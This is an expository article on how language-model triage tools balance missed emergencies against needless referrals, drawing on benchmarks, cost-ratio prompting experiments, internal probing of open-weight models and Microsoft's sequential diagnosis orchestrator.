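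The psychiatric study gives the clearest evidence that thresholds affect how many emergencies a chatbot misses. The 15 chatbots ranked the cases by urgency in much the same order but set different cutoffs between levels. Those that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Missing information does not explain the errors, since every message contained the facts needed to decide. Format also had little effect. When the researchers removed the definitions of the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the share of emergencies recognized rose from 94.4% to 96.2%. Two authors work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant.

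*CARE-Bench* shows how to separate a change in threshold from a change in ability. With the short instruction, Gemini Flash Lite's false urgent recommendations fell from 20.2% to 6.4%, while its missed urgent cases rose from 5.9% to 19.6%. That looks like a change in threshold, or a move along a ROC curve. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same false-alarm rate of 8.3%, but Opus missed 13.7% of urgent cases and Haiku missed 23.5%. A different threshold alone would not explain that gap, which suggests that Opus distinguishes urgent cases better. However, the gap amounts to only five of the 51 urgent stages.

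### What to vary before naming a cause

A tester investigating the missed asthma attacks should begin by writing several versions of the same patient, from one with a mild wheeze to one who can't finish a sentence, to find where the advice changes. Doctors could then judge whether that point is reasonable without having to agree on the correct letter for a single disputed vignette. The tester should run each version more than once, because models do not always give the same advice twice. When Xiao and colleagues resubmitted their questions in new conversations, the advice changed in a clinically important way for 6% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 and 15% with Grok 4.1.

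The tester should then change one feature at a time and keep the medical facts the same. For example, the tester can ask for a letter or free text, change which options the letters stand for, or score same-day care as its own level. If the advice stays the same across all these changes, format is probably not the cause. The tester can next add test results, or let the model ask questions and give it scripted answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted answers the most important experiment still missing from this research.

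If the failures remain, the tester can compare the model's probability of an emergency with the doctors' estimate, then change how serious the prompt says each kind of error is. If the estimates agree and the new prompt changes the model's advice but not its probability, the likely cause is how the model weighs errors. The contrast between the asthma and ketoacidosis replies suggests there may be more than one cause.

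Investigators have to do all of this on the product that patients use, because it may have hidden instructions and safety features that the underlying model lacks. When the Mount Sinai team tested ChatGPT Health, it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and one of its safety features was a banner offering a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only his symptoms, but in none when the message also included normal blood test results.

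## Telling a model how to weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals

If ChatGPT Health missed emergencies because it gave them too little weight, telling it to give them more should make it miss fewer. A sentence in the prompt that does this is a *cost instruction*. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (July 2026), Yamin and colleagues tried cost instructions on the vignettes from the Mount Sinai test. The version of ChatGPT Health used in that test was no longer available, so they tested GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on. They also tested GPT-5.4, two Claude models (Fable 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of DeepSeek V4 (Pro and Flash). Each model ran at three levels of reasoning, for 18 configurations in total.

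### What the models had to answer

One of the patients is a 58-year-old ex-smoker who passed red urine once that morning, without pain, and now feels fine. In one conversation, the model had to state the probability that he needed emergency care. In another, it had to answer yes or no on whether to send him to the emergency room now. Further conversations added a cost instruction to the yes-or-no question. The 10:1 version set the cost of a missed emergency at 10 and that of an unnecessary visit at 1, and told the model to choose "the decision that minimizes the expected cost".

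If a model puts this man's risk at 5%, it should answer no at 10:1, where the threshold is 9.1%, and yes at 100:1, where the threshold is about 1%. The team used 1:1 and six other ratios, with either error counting 5, 10 or 100 times as much as the other. They then used the model's stated probabilities to infer the ratio that each set of decisions implied.

The prompt that Yamin and colleagues published resembles an exercise in decision analysis, although they describe their instructions as ordinary language. It lists two numerical costs and tells the model that it has training in decision analysis. A clinic might prefer to write, "Treat sending home someone who needs emergency care as ten times as serious as sending in someone who does not." This states the same ratio, but models may not follow it as closely.

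### Similar rankings, different decisions

The main analysis covered 576 cases, of which 64 were clear emergencies. It left out 384 borderline cases, in which the physicians would have accepted either the emergency department or a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. At high reasoning, the models' stated probabilities ranked the cases very well, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99. The table compares decisions the models made without being told how to weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals.

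| System | Emergencies caught | False-alarm rate | Missed, of 64 | Needless referrals, of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 48% | about 10% | 33 | about 50 |
| Other models, high reasoning | 94–100% | 12–28% | 0–4 | about 60–140 |

Any of the other models would have caught at least 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and made at most about 90 more needless referrals. So on these cases, their defaults are better for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as a needless referral.

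Yamin and colleagues drew a ROC curve from each model's stated probabilities and marked its decisions on the same graph to distinguish poor estimates from poor weighting of errors. A low curve means the probabilities don't separate emergencies from other cases well, and telling the model how to weigh errors cannot fix that. If the curve is high but the decisions fall at its lower left, with few emergencies caught and few false alarms, the model probably requires too high a probability before it refers a patient. Decisions well below the curve suggest some other fault, because a suitable probability threshold would have caught more emergencies with the same number of false alarms.

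ChatGPT Health made relatively few needless referrals but also caught relatively few emergencies, while GPT-5-mini could catch many emergencies with few needless referrals. The team concluded that an implicit preference against over-referral could explain much of the under-triage. Telling GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without adding needless referrals.

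### What the weighting does not explain

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT Health's decisions fell below GPT-5-mini's curve, and the gap is probably large. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, a typical smooth curve with an AUROC of 0.95 reaches about 85% sensitivity, while ChatGPT Health reached 48%. Changing the threshold only moves a model along its curve, so it can't close this gap. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have applied one consistent trade-off.

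A model can have a high AUROC even if its probabilities are inaccurate, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. Model D, in the earlier example, missed most emergencies at 10:1 because it underestimated every risk. On a ROC graph, it would look the same as a well-calibrated model that gave missed emergencies little weight. For the 18 configurations, the team could distinguish the two problems by comparing each model's decisions with its own probabilities. They had no probabilities from ChatGPT Health, so it may have underestimated the risks rather than given missed emergencies little weight. Telling a model how to weigh the two errors might help in either case, since a lower threshold can make up for probabilities that are too low.

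ChatGPT Health also answered in a different format. It chose among four letters, while the models in the new study answered yes or no to a single question about the emergency room. On that question, GPT-5-mini's default configuration gave more weight to missed emergencies than to needless referrals, as did every other configuration. If ChatGPT Health really did weigh them the opposite way, the product's hidden instructions or the four-letter scale may be the reason. GPT-5-mini is still a reasonable stand-in for ChatGPT Health, because its decisions at medium or high reasoning matched the product's more closely than any other model's did.

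A more basic weakness is that the 64 emergency cases come from only four vignettes, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out, so each vignette accounts for 25 percentage points of sensitivity. Most of ChatGPT Health's misses came from the asthma scenario, and physicians disagree about whether it was a clear emergency. If the product had sent every asthma patient to emergency care, it would have caught 92% of the emergencies, close to the other models.

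### The expanded set of cases

Yamin and colleagues repeated the analysis on 1,248 cases, adding the borderline cases and 288 more based on textbook illnesses. The models ranked these cases less well, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.94 at high reasoning. ChatGPT Health's decisions were much closer to GPT-5-mini's curve. Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was 5 or 10 times as bad as a needless referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 30% and slightly increased needless referrals. This looks more like a simple change of threshold.

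This set has many more distinct patients, but it counts every borderline case as an emergency. In 448 of its 640 emergencies, the physicians would also have accepted a doctor's visit within two days. A model that sent all 192 clear emergencies to emergency care, but none of the borderline patients, would have a sensitivity of 30%, even though the physicians considered each of those decisions acceptable. The set is therefore good for studying how a model responds to instructions, but its miss rate overstates the danger to patients.

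### Default trade-offs in other tests

The default ratios of the 18 configurations varied with both the model and the reasoning level, so a company that lowers the reasoning level to save money may also change how its product weighs errors.

CARE-Bench, the staged benchmark by Hua and colleagues, shows that models' default behavior can differ widely. The table gives the results for five of the 11 models tested, with and without the short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

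| Model | Urgent cases missed: default | Urgent cases missed: with instruction | False urgent advice: default | False urgent advice: with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.9% | 11.8% | 26.6% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.7% | 9.8% | 18.3% | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.7% | 23.5% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.6% | 13.7% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 45.1% | 37.3% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

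By default, GPT-5.4 Mini missed few urgent cases and raised many false alarms, while Gemini Pro did the reverse. Telling the models to be "safe" was a poor substitute for stating a ratio. With that instruction, five of the 11 models missed a larger share of urgent cases, and eight gave less false urgent advice. It is unclear from the word "safe" which error to avoid, and the request for brevity may also have affected the advice. There were only 51 urgent stages, so the smallest of these changes amount to a single case.

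Prompts can also shift the balance without mentioning the consequences of each error. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts* tested two prompts based on how people reason in real situations. The share of self-care cases that models recognized rose from 13% to 25% with one prompt and 30% with the other. The models still caught 98% to 99% of emergencies, down from 100%, but these figures come from repeated trials of only two cases.

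The psychiatric study by Weilnhammer and colleagues gives better evidence that defaults differ mainly in their thresholds. For each chatbot, the researchers found the rule for relabelling its answers that most improved accuracy while keeping the patients in the same order of urgency. If a chatbot was too alarmist, the rule might change "within 24 to 48 hours" to "within a week". They then applied the rules to new messages about the same patients. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies. The rules might work less well on other patients.

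Nearly all the errors in that study (763 of 786) were toward more urgent care. GPT-5 recognized all 28 emergencies but chose the right level for only 2 of the 28 patients who needed an assessment within a week. A company can't assume a model that under-triages asthma will also under-triage psychiatric patients.

Models differ in how well they recognize danger, as well as in their thresholds for referral. On the high-risk respiratory questions from Xiao and colleagues, Grok 4.1 under-triaged far more often than ChatGPT-5.5, though their over-triage rates across all the questions were similar. ChatGPT-5.5 recognized all the warning signs in 88% of the high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 78% and Grok in 68%. Grok's extra misses therefore probably reflect weaker recognition of danger, and telling a model how to weigh the two errors would help less with that than with a threshold set too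 high.

A count of misses also doesn't show how serious they are. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less likely than several open-weight models to rate a patient's urgency several levels too low. Both also reported lower confidence when they made these severe errors, which could help a service decide which cases a person should check.

*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) compared three models on 200 synthetic fever cases based on data from Nigerian clinics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 immediately referred all 100 emergencies, but also 51 of the 60 patients who needed referral that day but not immediately. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, referred 23 of the emergencies immediately and the other 77 later the same day. Gabriel and Olawuyi, who work for a company that runs a triage service, report that the best model depends on the penalty assigned to each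 error. However, the average penalties they report for their "balanced" scenario are about twice what their counts imply, and those counts would put Claude first instead of Llama 3.3 70B, so the counts are more useful than the ranking.

*Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) tested newer models without telling them how to weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals. With reasoning turned off or down, five models classified 453 health conversations as an emergency, an emergency only under certain conditions, or not an emergency. Of the 134 conversations that physicians had judged not to be emergencies, GPT Sol called 3 an emergency, GPT Luna 6 and DeepSeek Flash none. These false-alarm rates are far below the 12% to 28% in the July study. But the models could put doubtful cases in the conditional group, so the low rates don't show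 that newer models are less cautious.

### How closely models followed a stated ratio

Yamin and colleagues tested how well models followed instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals. Using all 1,248 cases, they compared the ratio stated in each instruction with the ratio implied by the model's decisions. This comparison doesn't depend on which cases count as emergencies.

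| Configuration | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, with or without much reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely across most of the range |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, all reasoning levels | Moved in the right direction but not far enough |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with minimal or no reasoning | Barely moved |

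These results are better than those from the four diagnosis tasks, where cost instructions often failed to produce the target ratio and sometimes moved it the wrong way. Most of the models here are newer, and the task was simpler, with two possible answers and a clear consequence for each. The prompt also told the models to minimize expected cost. The study can't show which difference mattered most.

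The Claude models fell furthest short of the instructed ratio at extremes such as 1:10 and 100:1. This may matter little to a triage service that wants 5:1 or 10:1. Part of the shortfall at 100:1 could come from the measurement. If a model never states a probability between 1% and 5%, it will make the same decisions at 100:1 as at 20:1, so nobody could tell from its decisions which ratio it was using. But the GPT and DeepSeek models followed the instructions closely on the same cases, so the measurement probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

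A less obvious risk comes from the configurations whose decisions implied a high ratio whatever ratio was in the prompt. A hospital that tested only a 10:1 instruction might see many referrals and conclude that the model had followed it. Testing 1:10 as well would expose the problem, because a model that follows instructions should then refer far fewer patients, even though no emergency service would want that ratio in practice.

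Yamin and colleagues also tried giving the threshold directly, telling the model to answer yes if the probability was at least 0.09. The results were similar, and the models with reasoning turned off still kept to a narrow range of low thresholds, so working out a threshold from how bad each error is was not their only difficulty. For most configurations and instructions, between 80% and 100% of decisions fitted a single threshold applied to the model's stated probabilities.

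Even the models that followed the ratio closely may not have done so in the intended way. A model told that missed emergencies are much worse than needless referrals might lower its threshold for referral, as intended, or it might raise its estimate of the patient's risk. Either change would lead to more referrals and a higher implied ratio. The team could not tell them apart because it asked for probabilities in conversations that did not mention how to weigh the two errors.

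### Why small models struggle with cost instructions

In a follow-up study, *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) checked for this by having models state a probability and a decision in the same reply. They tested six small open-weight models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families on 200 cases from medicine, finance and other fields, with five cost ratios from 1:10 to 10:1. They described the costs in eight ways, for example as an insurance decision or a bet.

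When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same reply. A model told that a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm might state a risk of 30% and still choose not to act. The larger models did barely better than the smaller ones. Reasoning step by step cut the share of contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the six models, but the smallest models still contradicted themselves often.

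Mentioning costs also changed the probability estimates, although the evidence about each case stayed the same. In direct answers, the estimates moved by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond their normal random variation. So a cost instruction may distort a small model's estimate of the risk as well as change its threshold. GPT-5 with high reasoning showed little sign of this in the earlier diagnosis study, so the problem may be much smaller in frontier models.

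The team then trained the small models to keep their original probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models, trained to reason step by step, misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs were described in a way used in training. The training carried over well to new subjects but less well to new descriptions of the costs. When the team left one type of description out of the training, three of the six models did worse on it than they had by reasoning step by step without training. A hospital that trains its own model this way would need to test it again before rewording the instruction.

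In half of the cases, the team also replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence, such as one about how long the intervention would take. Without training, models that answered directly identified which costs were missing, or that none were, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. This ability matters because a triage tool will often not be told the costs. Yamin and colleagues recommend that it then ask for them or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety.

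## Testing whether open-weight models use the costs they are given

A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company may run an open-weight model on its own computers. Researchers can also examine such a model's internal workings, which lets them check separately whether it has the information needed for a decision and whether it uses that information in its answers. In September 2026, Liu and Ding's team made both checks on four models from 2024: the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

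### The same costs in three wordings

The patients came from the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, which covers 768 women aged 21 or over and records whether each developed diabetes within five years. Each prompt listed eight facts about one woman, such as her age, blood sugar and body mass index, and told the model to classify her diabetes risk with one word, HIGH or LOW. Most prompts also stated in one sentence how bad each error was. The team used 11 cost ratios, from 1:20 to 20:1, and three wordings. The table shows the wordings for a ratio of 10:1, with one sentence per column, read from top to bottom.

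| Part of the sentence | Original | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | The cost of a false negative (missing a patient who will develop diabetes) | Missing a patient who will develop diabetes | A missed diagnosis |
| Comparison | is 10 times | is 10 times as costly as | is 10-fold more serious than |
| False positive | the cost of a false positive (flagging a patient who will not develop diabetes) | flagging a patient who will not develop diabetes | an unnecessary alert |

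For ratios such as 1:10, the two errors swapped places. Paraphrase B is a little less precise than the others because "diagnosis" suggests an illness the woman already has, but no reasonable reader would take it as a reason to accept more misses.

### The mirror and coherence tests

Raising the ratio from 2:1 to 20:1 lowers the decision threshold from 33% to 4.8%, so a model should lean more toward HIGH. Changing it from 1:2 to 1:20 raises the threshold from 67% to 95%, so the model should lean more toward LOW. The *mirror test* checks for both shifts, because a model that merely reacts to a bigger number will shift the same way both times, and testing only one side would not reveal this.

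The team measured how strongly a model favored HIGH over LOW by converting the probabilities it gave each as its next word to log-odds. An increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of HIGH. A model passed with a given wording if the log-odds for most patients moved in the right direction on both sides.

The *coherence test* uses the five ratios on each side of 1:1, which make ten pairs per side. For each patient, the team checked whether the higher FN:FP ratio in each pair produced the stronger lean toward HIGH. They summarized the results for each side as Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, tau is the number of correctly ordered pairs minus the number of wrongly ordered pairs, divided by ten, so eight right and two wrong gives 0.6. The last column below shows the share of patients with a positive tau on both sides. Answers in random order would give about 17%.

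| Model | Wording | Change when misses become 20 times as bad instead of 2 (should be +) | Change when false alarms become 20 times as bad instead of 2 (should be −) | Patients ordered correctly on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Original | +0.71 | −0.24 | 77.7% |
| Llama 70B | A | +0.18 | +0.04 | 17.1% |
| Llama 70B | B | −0.14 | −0.22 | 37.8% |
| Qwen 32B | Original | +0.46 | −0.67 | 84.8% |
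| Qwen 32B | A | +0.15 | +0.26 | 9.8% |
| Qwen 32B | B | −1.45 | +0.08 | 0.1% |
| Llama 8B | Original | +0.07 | +0.12 | 1.2% |
| Llama 8B | A | +0.33 | +0.22 | 5.2% |
| Llama 8B | B | +0.14 | +0.12 | 1.8% |
| Qwen 7B | Original | +0.27 | +0.27 | 6.0% |
| Qwen 7B | A | +0.12 | +0.04 | 30.7% |
| Qwen 7B | B | −0.42 | −0.51 | 5.6% |

Only two of the 12 combinations passed both tests, and both used larger models with the original wording. With that wording, Qwen 7B moved toward HIGH by the same amount whichever error the larger number described. Telling Qwen 32B in paraphrase B that misses were ten times worse lowered its odds of HIGH by about three-quarters, the opposite of what the sentence implied.

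The mirror test result depends somewhat on which ratios are compared. Llama 70B with paraphrase A failed narrowly, with 48.7% of patients moving the right way when false alarms became worse. When the team compared 10 with 2 instead of 20 with 2, five combinations of model and wording met the majority rule, including all three wordings for Llama 70B. But the coherence test used all the ratios, and Llama 70B with paraphrase A did no better on it than random ordering would.

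The two tests also check only the direction and order of the changes, not their size, so a model could pass both while moving its threshold far too little. If a model's odds of HIGH are already 10 to 1, doubling them does not change its answer. On a ROC graph, the larger models' decisions formed two separate but close clusters, depending on which error was costlier, while the smaller models' decisions formed no distinct clusters. A hint to err toward HIGH or LOW when uncertain made the decisions spread out more, but the size of the ratio still made no clear difference.

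### Reading risk and costs inside the model

The models might have failed because they never represented the costs internally, or because they represented them but did not use them. The team used *linear probes* to investigate these two possibilities. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Qwen 7B has 28 layers, with 3,584 numbers in each list. A linear probe is a formula for predicting something, such as whether a patient will develop diabetes, from a weighted sum of those numbers.

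Suppose each list had only two numbers. The women who developed diabetes average (3, 5) and the others average (1, 5). Only the first number differs between the groups, so the probe puts a new woman in the diabetes group if her first number is above 2. Liu and Ding did the same with the full lists, taken at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They built each probe from some of the patients and tested it on the rest.

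At the best layer of each model, the probe for diabetes had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.83, about the same as conventional statistical methods. A second probe classified prompts by whether they made misses or false alarms the worse error. In the first 30 layers of Llama 70B, it separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00.

That perfect score may reflect only the wording of the prompts. The two kinds of prompt use the same words in a different order, and early layers mostly hold information about the text itself, so a probe can tell the prompts apart before the model has computed what either one implies for the patient. Probing late layers has a different problem, because they hold the answer the model is about to give, and a probe can recover HIGH or LOW from that almost by definition.

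The middle layers are more informative. In Llama 70B, probes could read both the patient's risk and the direction of the costs around layer 31, where the model was forming its decision. The probe's score for the costs then fell by nearly 20%. Liu and Ding consider this drop consistent with the model combining costs and risk, but it would also occur if the model discarded the costs.

The team then applied the mirror test to the activations. If the activations represent what a cost means for the decision, a probe built to distinguish 20:1 from 2:1 should rank 1:20 and 1:2 the wrong way round. In Llama 70B the probe never did this and instead picked out the larger number on both sides of the ratio. This suggests that the activations mainly represented the size of the number, and only weakly which error it belonged to.

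### Why readable information may go unused

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a model's activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later steps never use, just as a patient's file may record a blood group her doctor never considered. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) demonstrated this with models trained to judge how two sentences relate. Probes could recover grammatical properties, such as verb tense, about as well from models that could not use the property for their task as from ordinary ones.

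A more direct test is to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried this on Qwen 7B with 400 cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. A probe separated the hazards from the harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, but the model's replies flagged only 45% of the hazards.

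Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action. That figure overstates the gap, because a model that ranks cases perfectly will still miss many hazards if its threshold is too high. A better method of scoring the replies raised the share of hazards flagged from 45% to 73%. The probe's task was also easier than its score suggests. One physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages, so a probe that detected only the source of a case would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

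The most successful intervention took the average difference between the model's activations for hazards it had caught and those for hazards it had missed, then added a large multiple of this difference while the model replied. This corrected 19 of 79 misses but lost 4 of 65 correct detections. Those counts cover hazards only, so part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for flagging any case. At a tenth of the strength, the method worked no better than a random change. Adjusting the 20 internal features most associated with hazards changed no answers.

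These results leave open whether the model uses the information the probe detects, because each intervention on Qwen 7B changed only one layer and later layers may have compensated. They show that detecting information inside a model is much easier than using it to correct the model's decisions. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate check that flags doubtful cases for a person to review.

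### What the models do when nobody states the costs

Liu and Ding also recorded the four models' decisions on prompts without a cost sentence. The last column gives the sensitivity that a typical smooth ROC curve with the probe's AUROC would reach at the same false-alarm rate.

| Model | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity expected from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 98% | 72% | 97% |
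| Llama 8B | 88% | 51% | 90% |
| Qwen 32B | 95% | 62% | 95% |
| Llama 70B | 93% | 53% | 92% |

The last column closely matches the models' actual sensitivity, so by default they seem to use nearly all the risk information the probe could find. Their weakness on this task is in handling costs.

All four models lean toward HIGH, some more than others. Among 300 women of whom 100 will develop diabetes, Qwen 7B would catch five more cases than Llama 70B and wrongly flag 38 more women. Choosing Qwen 7B for those extra cases makes sense only if a miss is more than about 7.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The wording of the task may explain some of the lean, because many doctors would call a woman's risk high if she had a 20% chance of developing diabetes within five years, even though she probably won't develop it.

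Telling the models that both errors were equally bad moved all four toward LOW. For the typical patient, Llama 70B's odds of HIGH fell by about two-thirds. This shift is in the right direction if the default threshold was below 50%. However, the team compared this prompt only with one without a cost sentence, so an irrelevant extra sentence might have had a similar effect.

### Newer models and the role of reasoning

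The diabetes study tested two-year-old models that had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. The prompt stated the costs but never told the models to minimize them. The data are also old and widely used, and *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) warns that popular tables of this kind are likely to be in models' training data. If a model had memorized the outcomes, risk would look easier to read from the model than it is. Memorization probably had little effect here, since the probes did no better than conventional methods, and it would not explain why a paraphrase reversed a model's response to costs.

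Some newer open-weight models follow stated costs. In the triage study by Yamin and colleagues, both DeepSeek V4 models did so closely when they reasoned first, but barely responded to the costs with reasoning off. Reasoning is not always enough. In Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis tasks, DeepSeek R1, which also reasons, moved in the wrong direction more often than any other model. Llama 4 Scout tended to overshoot in those tasks.

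Newer training alone does not seem to solve the problem either. Yamin and colleagues trained small models from 2026. Before that training, the models' direct answers often contradicted their own probabilities. Step-by-step reasoning helped the larger of these models most. Together these results suggest that the one-word format caused much of the failure in the diabetes study, but nobody has yet run the mirror test on the same patients with reasoning turned on.

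After Yamin and colleagues trained the models to answer directly, the models still misapplied the costs in 16% to 43% of cases when the prompt presented those costs in a kind of scenario absent from training. Dividing the work between two trained copies of a model gave the best overall results. One copy checked whether the prompt gave both costs, and if it did, the other made the decision. For five of the six models, this method was right in 88% to 99% of cases, including cases where it correctly identified a missing cost.

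### Sensitivity to wording in open medical models

Other tests of open models have varied the wording but not the costs of errors. They show that changes with no medical meaning can alter an answer, even in models adapted for medicine. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, on multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the options changed 59% of its answers. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its accuracy by 5.7%, so a hospital can't assume that reasoning will help every open model.

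In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (2026), MedGemma's accuracy on questions about pneumonia in medical images rose from 56% to 75% when the order of the answer options was reversed. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model to play a role lowered accuracy in all five models tested. Meditron-7B, which had extra medical training but none in following instructions, failed almost completely on structured questions. Such a model could have extensive knowledge of diabetes and still be unable to apply a cost ratio.

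Rewording a case can also change its medical facts by accident. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) guarded against this by keeping only the cases in which most clinicians gave the same verdict on both versions. On one triage question, a Qwen model's accuracy still fell from 78.5% to 67.1% when the case used colourful language. An uncertain tone also lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, a closed model, from 96.0% to 86.6% on another question.

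*When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* recommends asking each multiple-choice question with the options in several orders and withholding an answer when the results disagree. A hospital could similarly state the cost ratio in several wordings and send a patient's case to a clinician if the model's advice changes.

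## Deciding when to order another test and when to stop

When a model's diagnosis is uncertain, the model can pass the case to a clinician, as in the three-action rule described earlier, or gather more information first. Most diagnosis proceeds one question or test at a time. Each test costs money, takes time and may harm the patient, as radiation from a scan can, so it is worth ordering only if its result could change what the doctor does next.

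### What a test is worth

The man with chest pain has a 10% risk of a heart attack. The blood test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The hospital uses a cost ratio of 10:1, so a missed heart attack counts as 10 units of harm and a needless admission as 1. Among 1,000 patients like him, admitting everyone causes 900 units of harm, and sending everyone home causes 1,000. Testing them and following the results misses 10 heart attacks and admits 180 people needlessly, which causes 280 units. The test therefore prevents 620 units of harm compared with admitting everyone, the better policy without it, or 0.62 per patient. It is worth ordering if its price, delay and risks together are less bad than 0.62 of a needless admission.

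Suppose the hospital has a second test that is as accurate as the first, and the two tests' errors are unrelated. The table gives the second test's value per patient, before subtracting its cost.

| First result | Risk after first result | Risk if second is positive | Risk if second is negative | Value at 10:1 | Value at 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 33.3% | 69.2% | 5.9% | 0.20 | 0 |
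| Negative | 1.4% | 5.9% | 0.2% | 0 | 0.05 |

At 10:1, the threshold for admission is 9.1%. If the first result was negative, even a positive second result leaves the man's risk at 5.9%, so he goes home either way and the second test has no value, even if it is free. If the first result was positive, a negative second result would let him go home, so the test has some value.

The pattern reverses at a ratio of 16:1. At 20:1 the threshold is 4.8%, so a patient with one positive and one negative result should be admitted to hospital, and retesting helps only those whose first result was negative. A model's decision about which patients to keep testing therefore depends on a cost ratio, whether or not someone chose that ratio.

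### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, a system for complex cases, makes these choices throughout an investigation. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases published between 2017 and 2025. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026.

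In the simulation, a doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to one diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full published case and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Another model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same as for the true diagnosis. Each visit costs $300, and the test prices come mostly from a large US health system's 2023 price list.

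The orchestrator has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely illnesses and updates their probabilities after each finding. Another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between those illnesses. A third argues against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel then agrees to ask a question, order tests or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis.

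The table gives the 2025 results. The orchestrator used OpenAI's o3 model in all three settings.

| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

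Combining several panels costs $4,788 more per patient than the budgeted setting and yields 5.6 more correct diagnoses per 100 patients, or about $85,000 per additional correct diagnosis. That may be worth paying if the diagnosis leads to a cure, but it is hard to justify if nothing can be done for the patient.

With o3, the panel mainly saved money. The rise in accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9% was not statistically significant, but the fall in cost was. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) also attributes most of the performance to the underlying models. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that the elaborate structure of AMIE, Google's diagnostic system, also helped weaker models most.

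One case shows how the panel saved money. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered tests including a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the start, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital. In answer to its question about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it. A blood test supported his account, and the investigation cost $795.

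### Objections to the comparison with doctors

The physicians in the 2025 study could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the physicians also lacked textbooks, imaging resources and colleagues, and that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions. Nori and colleagues reply that a search could have found the published case and its answer. They concede that doctors normally have these aids and would refer many such patients to specialists.

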